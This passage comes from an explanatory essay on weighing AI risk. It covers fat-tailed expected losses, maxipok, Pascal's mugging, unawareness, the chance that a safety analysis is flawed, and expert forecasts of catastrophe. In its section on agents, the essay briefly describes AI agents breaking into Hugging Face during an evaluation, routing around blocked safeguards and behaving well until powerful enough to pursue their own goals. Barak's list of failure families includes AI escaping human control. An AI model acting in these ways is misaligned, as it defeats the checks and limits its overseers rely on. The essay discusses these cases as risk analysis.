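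Nordhaus raised a further objection that matters more for setting priorities, which is that the theorem does not include policies. A tail matters to a decision only to the extent that the decision can change it. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, for example, they should not influence what a government does, however large the expected loss from them.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that analysts can easily remove the infinity, but that their results then depend on exactly how they remove it. His original article gives an example with a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If civilization is worth 1,000 times present consumption per person and η is 2, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. Nobody knows the right multiple, and the same formula gives 33% for a multiple of 100 and 98% for a multiple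 of 10,000.

The two economists agreed more than they appear to in this exchange. Nordhaus distinguished cases in which the tail greatly changes the best policy from cases in which there is no best policy at all. He illustrated the difference with building codes. A city might forbid building within 100 meters of a fault after considering earthquakes that happen once a century. As it considers rarer and rarer earthquakes, the safe distance may grow and then level off, or it may keep growing without limit, so that no distance is best. Nordhaus had found no real case of endless growth, but he still recommended careful attention to tail events, including "robotic enslavement".

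Human extinction is a finite loss if only people now alive count, so AI need not produce the infinite expected loss that Weitzman derived. The expected loss is still sensitive to how bad the worst case is, and much more so if future generations count too.

### The value of the best outcomes

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that the accessible universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year's delay in settling it loses an enormous amount of potential happiness. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as much happiness as possible should still put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 1% of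 that, or a delay of 10 million years.

Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calculated that, even without settling other planets, about 10^16 people would live in the future if the Earth supported a billion at a time for another billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

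A government that followed Maxipok and used the forecast above would try to reduce the 5% chance of catastrophe and pay little attention to the differences between the other four outcomes. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes this approach, for example in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, because futures that avoid catastrophe can still differ enormously in value.

Bostrom's argument for preventing extinction depends on the good end of the range, because he thinks extinction is so bad mainly for ruling out such a good future. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes how people apply this argument to AI. They say that even a slight reduction in existential risk outweighs faster progress, and that slowing AI down would reduce the risk. But AI systems that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to settle the galaxy themselves. Whether that future would be nearly worthless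 depends on whether such systems could have lives worth living.

The argument also assumes that creating happy people is as good as making existing people happy. Someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to want faster AI development, because the longer any new cures take to arrive, the more of those people will die first.

Some utilitarians conclude that the chance of utopia matters more than the chance of doom. They compare extinction, which they value at zero, with a mediocre future in which 10 billion happy people live around each star, and a utopia that turns all available energy into good experiences. The utopia could be worth 10^15 times as much as the mediocre future. On these figures, raising the chance of utopia by one in a trillion is worth more than replacing certain extinction with a certain mediocre future.

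The calculation depends heavily on what counts as utopia. Many people would hate a universe of nothing but simulated pleasure, and most would call 10 billion happy people around each star a triumph. A compromise that gave half the universe to each ideal would still achieve half the utilitarian value and might be much easier to bring about. The calculation also leaves out futures full of suffering, which could be as bad as utopia is good. Preventing extinction makes utopia more likely, since extinction would rule it out.

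Expected value doesn't automatically favor caution, because giving the good end its full weight can also justify taking risks. In the imaginary forecast, suppose faster AI development would move three percentage points of probability from little change to the near-best future and one from little change to catastrophe. The expected value would rise by 1, so a government that followed it would speed up. If the near-best future were worth +50 instead of +100, the expected value would fall by 0.5, and the same government would slow down.

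### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The main criticism of this reasoning is that it would let tiny chances of vast outcomes govern every decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom wrote a short dialogue about it in 2009. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him. Pascal doesn't believe him, but admits that the chance isn't quite zero. If Pascal puts it at one in a quadrillion, the mugger can promise a thousand quadrillion happy days, and handing over the wallet will bring a thousand happy days in expectation. However low Pascal sets the chance, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to offset it.

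Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks a chance at a large enough prize above any certain good, however small the chance. Expected value theory is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard this is to avoid in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The person can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then swap that for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks worth making. After 1,000 swaps, the chance of getting any extra years is 37%. After 50,000, it is about two in 10^22, and the person will almost certainly die at once.

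Beckstead and Thomas call someone who makes every swap reckless. They call someone who stops at some point timid, because that person would not accept a tiny increase in risk there for any increase in the reward, however large. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of these three unattractive features.

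Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argued that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. For people who reject it, which of two options is better may depend on how much good there has been in distant times and places that neither option can affect. They might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between two charities, which seems absurd.

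Bradley Monton defended the timid answer in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposing that people treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He put his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion but allowed that other people might reasonably choose differently. The idea goes back to the 18th century, when the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and men of that age did not usually worry about it.

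A threshold deals with the mugger, but it creates a problem when small risks add up. The chance of a fatal crash on a single car journey is far below one in 10,000, so a driver who applied Buffon's threshold to each journey would never wear a seat belt. Yet roughly one American in a hundred dies in a road accident. People who ignore small probabilities therefore need a way to decide which risks to add together before they apply the threshold.

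### Whether the problem arises at 1% to 10%

The AI risk estimates people usually argue about are far above these thresholds. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is over a thousand times Buffon's threshold, and even 1% is a hundred times as high. Yudkowsky, who gave Pascal's mugging its name, thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so his case for stopping it doesn't rely on a tiny probability.

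If AI has a 1% to 10% chance of causing human extinction, the case for concern doesn't depend on counting astronomical numbers of future people. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive means 80 million deaths in expectation, about as many as in the Second World War. A policy that lowered the chance by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives in expectation.

Skeptics can reply that the true probability is far below 1%. Jerry Kaplan, for instance, calls extinction by AI a made-up risk. This is a dispute about evidence, which accusations of fanaticism don't settle. But someone unsure of the probability should average the possible values, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. A skeptic who otherwise puts the risk at zero would therefore have to give Hubinger's 10% less than one chance in a thousand of being right for the average to fall below Buffon's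 threshold.

Even when a risk is large, each person's influence on it may be very small, so tiny probabilities can still enter the calculation. A donor who lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight people now alive in expectation, which might compare well with giving to other charities. A donor who lowered it by one in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of a life. This donor could call the gift the best available only by counting vast numbers of future people, which is much like Pascal's reasoning with the mugger. Governments and large AI companies differ from these donors because their decisions might change the risk noticeably.

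Maximizing expected value can also mean taking alarming gambles when none of the probabilities are small. *Mourning a life without AI*, a personal essay about superintelligence, describes a button that has a 60% chance of killing whoever presses it and a 15% chance of sending them to a utopia for billions of years. The writer would be very scared to press it, although its expected value is far higher than that of a normal life. Ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't help here, so someone who wants to justify refusing has to value the extra billions of years less, or use a decision rule that gives more weight to bad outcomes than expected value does.

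## The argument from problems nobody has thought of

One argument for focusing on the full range of outcomes is that forecasts leave out problems nobody has thought of. To calculate an expected value, people list outcomes and give them probabilities that add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a problem nobody has described. People also picture a moderate future from an incomplete list of problems that AI might cause, by asking how likely each one is and how well society would cope. Leaving out the unknown problems has the same effect on the forecast as assuming they would make no difference, so the moderate future looks safer and better understood than it is.

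Hardly anyone would claim that the list is complete. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021), gives the example of early industrialists, who could not weigh the risk of global warming because the idea was far beyond the science of their day. The economists Grant and Quiggin have shown formally how people can infer from such experience that they are probably overlooking something now, even if they can't say what. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had thought hard about the risks of AI, conceded in 2026 that they had paid too little attention to what could go wrong during development and testing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sorted the risks of powerful AI into five categories. The last covers unknown problems and indirect effects, which Quartz summarized as cultural, psychological and social changes that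 arrive too fast for norms to form.

It is less clear that everyone forecasts from a list of problems. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose histories include the surprises they brought. A forecast based on such history therefore includes some allowance for unknown problems without naming any. That allowance is about right if AI is as surprising as electricity was, and too small if AI is more surprising.

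Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) point out that people can't assign a probability to a possibility they have never imagined. A forecaster who divides 100% among the known outcomes may still expect surprises, but the forecast will be right only if those surprises turn out, on average, as good or as bad as the known outcomes.

An incomplete list means that people understand the moderate future less well than they think, but it makes that future less safe only if the unknown developments are worse, on average, than the known ones. Some unknown problems may also be moderate, like the slow damage to social trust that many people blame on social media. An incomplete list is therefore not in itself a reason to shift attention from ordinary harms to extinction.

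### The chance that an analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much difference an omission can make to an estimate of risk. Their starting point is that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that the analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the overall probability is

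P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The formula also applies when experts call a catastrophe impossible. They have shown only that its probability is zero if everything they believe is correct, so there may still be a real risk because they could be wrong.

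To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose that an analysis of the known problems puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the analysis has missed something important, and that the risk is 10% if it has. The overall risk is then 80% of 1% plus 20% of 10%, or 2.8%. The next table shows the overall risk for other figures.

| Risk if the analysis is sound | Chance that something is missing | Risk if something is missing | Overall risk |
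|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.82% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 20% | 50% | 89% |

The correction is largest, relative to the original estimate, for people who say the risk is almost zero. Someone who starts from 0.001% ends up with an estimate two thousand times higher, close to that of someone who started from 1%. The correction matters much less for an estimate like Evan Hubinger's, which is more than 10%, and it lowers the estimate of anyone nearly certain of disaster. Yudkowsky, for instance, has to allow for unknown reasons why superintelligence might not kill everyone.

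Flaws are common enough for the correction to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. Errors in arithmetic are more common. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and one check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

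An analysis can fail for reasons other than a miscalculation. In 1954 American physicists exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists knew the relevant theory but applied it too narrowly. Lord Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth is closer to a problem nobody has thought of. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His figure was far too low because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, so he could not have found the error by checking his work.

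The main test case came from particle physics. Some people feared that colliders might create black holes or a form of matter, called strange matter, that would consume the Earth. One influential study put the risk from strange matter at a collider at Brookhaven in New York below two in a billion per year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk the study reported.

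The argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this five years after the collider started running. Their corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, a smaller upper limit than the original. Experts had missed something important, which fits the argument from unknown problems, but the mistake had not hidden a larger danger.

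Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the safety case spoke of a probability below one in 10^40, though nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. The collider has since run for years without harm, but any of these estimates would have made that the likely result.

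The method's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the analysis is wrong. Researchers can study how often experts make mistakes, but they have no comparable record of how often a mistake about AI conceals a catastrophe. The 10% in the invented example is a guess, and the table shows that the overall risk falls slightly if the right figure is 0.1%. The formula is a theorem of probability and holds for every technology, but a forecaster who uses it still has to estimate how bad the overlooked possibilities might be.

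Independent arguments can reduce the uncertainty. Physicists assessing the safety of the Geneva collider first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes without harm. Finally, the physicists calculated that if stable, neutral black holes could consume the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The world would be in danger only if all of these arguments failed. A safety case for AI would likewise benefit from independent safeguards, such as a bank's financial controls alongside tests of the AI model.

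### Reasoning about outcomes one is unaware of

Philosophers call it "unawareness" when people leave a possibility out of a decision because it hasn't occurred to them. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone deciding whether to keep renting a flat or buy one. The renter wonders whether the rent will rise, and later realizes that the landlord might sell the flat, a new possibility inconsistent with all those already considered. The renter may also realize that interest rates matter, which divides the existing outcomes into more detailed ones. Forecasts of AI can be incomplete in both ways. "AI stays under human control" covers many futures that differ greatly in value, and some futures don't fit any category in the forecast.

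Forecasters can allow for possibilities they have not thought of by adding an "everything else" entry to their list and giving it a probability and a value like any other. Philosophers call this entry a catch-all hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can reason about every other way the world might be, because nobody could grasp what that includes. They favor a more modest catch-all that stands for the possibilities a person suspects they have left out. The philosopher de Canson is less worried, and argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that standard probability theory can handle catch-alls as it stands.

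The catch-all can determine which option is better. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policymaker considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In every outcome the policymaker can list, spraying is better than doing nothing. The policymaker may still rationally refuse to spray if the unlisted outcomes seem bad enough. As an invented example, suppose the listed outcomes have a combined probability of 80% and favor spraying by 10 points on average. Spraying is then the better choice unless it is worse than doing nothing by more than 40 points, on average, in the other 20%. People can argue about whether surprises that bad are plausible, even if they can't describe one.

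Steele and Stefánsson suggest leaving more room for the unknown when a situation is new or complex. They think a policymaker might reasonably judge the catch-all, which covers the possibilities nobody has thought of, to be bad because earlier technologies had unforeseen and damaging effects. They also argue that if forecasters expect a longer list of possibilities to raise their estimate of risk on average, they should raise it today, provided that learning of new possibilities is the only thing that will have changed. Forecasters who have already made the right allowance for the unknown still expect surprises, but don't expect them to raise or lower their estimate on average. Those who raise their estimate of AI risk whenever somebody describes a new problem have reason to suspect that their allowance is too small.

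Some discoveries would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls these "crucial considerations". The risk of extinction is one in his own argument about settling the universe, because it reverses what looked like a case for speed. In the same talk, he describes "deliberation ladders", sequences in which each new consideration reverses the conclusion again. Anyone partway through such a sequence has a strong argument for a policy but cannot tell whether the next consideration would reverse it.

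DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarizes a series of 2025 essays that takes this worry furthest. On this view, we understand the consequences of any action across the whole future so coarsely that any value we gave the catch-all would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni concludes that people who try to weigh all consequences impartially can't justify preferring one action to another. This problem, known as cluelessness, threatens every attempt to set priorities over the very long term. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer to it.

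This criticism applies less to the modest use of the catch-all than to calculations about the whole cosmos. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgment about familiar problems they understand well. A city deciding whether to let an AI system control its water supply can look at how earlier control systems failed and how quickly engineers could return to manual operation. It has much more evidence than someone judging whether slowing AI down would improve the next billion years.

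### Whether unknown benefits cancel unknown problems

A natural objection is that the unknown includes benefits and safeguards as well as problems. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal did not know that it was also better for the climate. If nobody knows whether the surprises will be mostly good or mostly bad, perhaps forecasters should assume that they cancel out and consider only the known factors.

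Ord and colleagues considered this objection but answered it only for very small estimates. If an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only barely lower. Their answer doesn't work for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, because unknown safeguards could lower that figure as easily as unknown dangers could raise it.

DiGiovanni makes the more general reply that ignorance about the direction of the surprises doesn't show that the good and bad ones balance exactly. Even if they did balance today, the next discovery would change what people had reason to expect from the rest and end the balance. This is a good reason not to assume exact cancellation, but it isn't a reason to expect unknown problems to outweigh unknown benefits.

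Unknown developments can change the expected value even when their probability is spread evenly over good and bad outcomes. The table below shows the earlier invented forecast with 20% of the probability set aside for unknown developments and divided equally among the five outcomes.

| Outcome | Value | Known list only | With 20% for the unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | +100 | 10% | 12% |
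| Good | +10 | 35% | 32% |
| Little change | 0 | 30% | 28% |
| Bad | −10 | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | −200 | 5% | 8% |
| **Median outcome** | | little change | little change |
| **Expected value** | | +1.5 | −2.8 |

The median again stays the same, but the expected value falls below zero because the extremes become more likely and the catastrophe is twice as bad as the near-best future is good. If the near-best future were worth +400, the same change would raise the expected value from 31.5 to 33.2. Allowing for the unknown therefore makes the extremes matter more, but whether it makes the overall prospect better or worse depends on how good or bad people consider those extremes to be.

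Irreversible harm is a better reason for treating good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a new AI system holds one surprise, equally likely to be a benefit worth +50 or a permanent harm worth −50. Releasing it now has an expected value of zero. If a year of testing would reveal the surprise but reduce the benefit to 40, waiting has an expected value of half of 40, or 20, because the system would be released only if the surprise is good. Waiting preserves most of the benefit and avoids a harm that could never be undone.

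The advantage of waiting disappears if they can correct the harm after release. Suppose they would notice the harm quickly and stop it after a loss of 5 points. Releasing the system at once would then be worth 22.5, which is better than waiting. Unknown problems are therefore a reason for caution when the harm would be permanent and testing would reveal it with only a modest loss. When people can reverse the harm, uncertainty can favor trying things out, as supporters of a middle focus say. Delay can also do permanent harm, because people die waiting for cures and a permanent ban might deprive humanity of most of what it could have achieved.

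### Whether anyone can act on a danger without a description

Another objection is that a catch-all doesn't describe any particular danger, so a government can't write a law against it or train inspectors to look for it. Some unknown possibilities also make no difference to the decision. Steele and Stefánsson note that people choosing a pension can ignore a meteorite that would kill everyone, because it would ruin every investment equally. If the unknown problems of AI would be equally bad under every policy, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies either.

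Many unforeseen problems would be worse under some policies than others, because the damage would depend on how widely people relied on an AI system and whether they could still withdraw it. Steele and Stefánsson compare reasoning under unawareness to defensive driving. A driver who can't see a pothole can still drive in a way that limits the damage from hitting one. Governments can also build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, without knowing what the shock will be.

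Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, defend precaution as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavorable surprises. *Climate Change*, a University of Queensland publication, explains that they consider it too strong to say everyone should always keep things as they are, because that would rule out projects that surprises could not damage much. A pilot project may reveal hazards without exposing people to large losses, and a fallback option limits the loss if something goes wrong. For AI, this could mean releasing a system to a few users first, or keeping trained staff who could take over its work. For the risk analysis itself, Ord and colleagues propose that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real.

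These measures work best against problems that appear early and on a small scale. A pilot project with one coal-fired factory would not have revealed global warming, which took a century of emissions from thousands of them. A pilot could also miss an AI system that behaved well until it had enough power to pursue its own goals. General preparation reduces the harm from some unknown problems, but nobody knows what share of them.

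*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a 2026 reply to DiGiovanni, recommends setting the unknown aside on practical grounds and preferring simple, robust arguments. In practice this differs little from precaution with a fallback, since the argument for keeping a fallback is about as simple as any. Neither approach is enough for a government to decide whether to spend its next million on preventing extinction or discrimination, because that decision requires claims about particular dangers, and a catch-all for unknown problems contains none.

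### Whether the argument applies to every technology

Critics can also object that the argument proves too much. Every technology might have unknown problems, so the same reasoning would have counted against railways and refrigerators. Ord and colleagues responded to an extreme version of this objection, that nobody can rule out dropping a pencil destroying the world. They replied that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks balance. *Big bang, low bar* answers the related worry about Pascal's mugging by arguing that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny.

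Neither reply fully meets the objection. The probabilities people quote for AI mostly concern dangers they can describe, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal, and provide little information about dangers nobody has described. The reply about the pencil doesn't cover railways, which plainly could cause harm. It is more accurate to accept that the argument applies to every new technology and ask how large an allowance for unforeseen problems each one needs. Steele and Stefánsson's test of novelty and complexity would call for a small allowance for a new refrigerator and a large one for the first attempt to cool the planet. Coal-burning factories would have deserved a large allowance too, although their owners could not have known which problems it would cover.

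AI may deserve a larger allowance for unforeseen problems than most tools because some AI systems are agents. Engineers can list the loads a bridge will carry and the ways its parts could fail, and they usually come to know the bridge better the longer it stands. An agent works out for itself how to reach a goal, and if a safeguard blocks one route, it may look for another. A more capable agent can find routes that its designers missed, so their list of possible problems tends to become less complete as the agent improves. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation are an early example of agents straying far from the task their testers intended.

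This difference is a matter of degree. Coal was not an agent, yet it caused one of the largest unforeseen problems in history. If the normal-technology view is right that institutions can limit capable agents, the record of earlier technologies is a fair guide to the surprises ahead. Capable AI could also find unknown problems before they cause harm, including flaws in its own safeguards. The case for an unusually large allowance for unforeseen problems therefore depends on whether people can keep control of such agents.

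Policies meant to prevent disaster can have unknown effects too. A worldwide halt to AI development would also be new and complex, and nobody could list all its possible effects. Someone who distrusts a forecast because it omits unknown problems should equally distrust the forecast that a halt would go well, and should prefer a halt that governments could lift.

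## The objection that no one can prioritise across the whole range

A government that accepts the case for looking at every outcome still has to decide what to do first. Critics give three reasons why it can't: the list of possible outcomes is too long to rank, nobody knows how likely the extreme ones are, and nobody can tell whether an action aimed at the distant future would do good or harm.

### Too many scenarios

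Anyone can always add another scenario to a list of possible futures, and each addition competes for attention with those already there. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that governments have to prioritize and don't worry much about alien invasions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to rank the risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used an earlier review of 1,725 risks, which had sorted most of them into 24 groups. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate how much harm each group of risks would do within five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons.

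The highest-ranked risks scored almost the same. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each averaged 3.49, the centralization of power 3.47, and false information 3.44. When the experts named the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of their lists.

Some of this tie comes from the method. The scale's top level began at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so extinction could score no higher than an accident that cost $100 billion. The groups also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Merging those two groups might have changed the order.

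The tie doesn't support focusing on the middle of the range either. The 24 groups include discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, and people can add moderate harms to a list as easily as they can add catastrophes. A government that removed every catastrophe from the list would still have to choose among the remaining harms.

A government can set priorities without ranking outcomes, because it chooses between actions. Suppose five risks each carry an expected loss of 20. One program would halve a single risk, for a gain of 10. Another, at the same cost, would reduce all five by 15%, for a gain of 15. The second program is better, even though the five risks are equally large.

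Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to imagine that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe then fell from about 17% to 7% for competitive races and from 18% to 11% for centralized power. The experts therefore expected such efforts to help more with one risk than the other, though the two were almost equally severe. These estimates are a weak guide to budgeting because the question didn't specify any policies, and the experts may have imagined different ones. But Saeri and colleagues point out that people can use the same AI model for cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards on the model itself could reduce several risks at once.

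Many scenarios also share causes, so people can group them. Boaz Barak, who helped write the *Five Worlds* essay and has posts at OpenAI and Harvard, did this in July 2026 in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He sorted the ways in which advanced AI might turn out very badly into five overlapping families:

- people misuse AI to cause a catastrophe;
- AI systems escape human control;
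- a few people gain power over everyone else;
- authoritarian countries come to dominate democracies;
- many smaller failures combine into what he calls a "hot mess".

Barak guesses that if things go badly, it will be through the hot mess. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centers, and companies reserve their scarce computing power for their richest clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government restricts the best models to laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret program, and eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. Almost every event before that point is the kind of moderate harm that supporters of a middle focus want to discuss. A government would miss how this catastrophe came about if it studied only the two ends of the range, or if it treated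 each moderate harm separately.

The grouping helps because some actions would help against most of the families. Barak lists better technical safety, stronger defenses against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, laws against AI surveillance, access to strong AI models for the bodies that oversee governments, and a wide distribution of the economic gains. Technical safety, for example, would make a loss of control less likely, and officials need it before they can trust AI to help with oversight. Other measures help against one family but make another worse. Restricting the best models to a few trusted users could prevent misuse but concentrate power.

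### Probabilities without a basis

Comparing actions by expected value requires probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI that is good enough to base policy on. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class, but extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither provides evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the deaths AI has already caused would probably suggest a very low risk, but that estimate would cover only present technology.

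People can also calculate a probability from a precise model. Poker players do this from the rules of the game, and astronomers combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

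A good record on other questions doesn't show whose judgment to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always give the true probability, except that one never goes below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart with confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

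Published estimates vary widely. The best-known attempt to narrow them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more.

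The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest, but newer exercises have not brought agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers that 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk gave its organizers in February 2026. The institute also regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the panel's answers on catastrophe.

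| Who answered | When | Outcome by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Skeptical group | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |
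| Expert panel, if AI advances slowly | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI advances rapidly | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 10% |

Individual estimates vary more widely. The safety leaders' ranged from 5% to 95%, even though most people at such a meeting already thought the danger was serious enough to work on. The commentator Prakash Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan) told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that he put the chance of doom by 2050 at probably 0%, and perhaps 5% at the high end.

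Different definitions explain part of the spread. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, a loss that might not make the future bad. Definitions can't explain the disagreement within the tournament, because everyone there answered the same question.

The expert panel's two figures are more useful than a single estimate would be. The panel thought a catastrophe would be five times as likely if AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030 as it would be if AI remained a capable assistant. So some of the uncertainty is about how fast AI advances, which people can observe. A government could prepare strict measures now and bring them in only if AI advanced quickly.

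Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argued that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vague one. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, when Foreign Policy ran an article calling an invasion unlikely, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of one by the end of 2022 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

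This example supports forecasting in general more than forecasts of extinction, because invasions had happened many times before and the outcome was known within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind, as well as forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel. Both men object to using extinction estimates to justify public policy, especially policy that restricts people's freedom.

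A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty counts against both sides. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their best answer is the political principle that a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This is a serious objection to a ban on advanced AI, but it has little force against research funding or a duty to report accidents, which restrict people much less.

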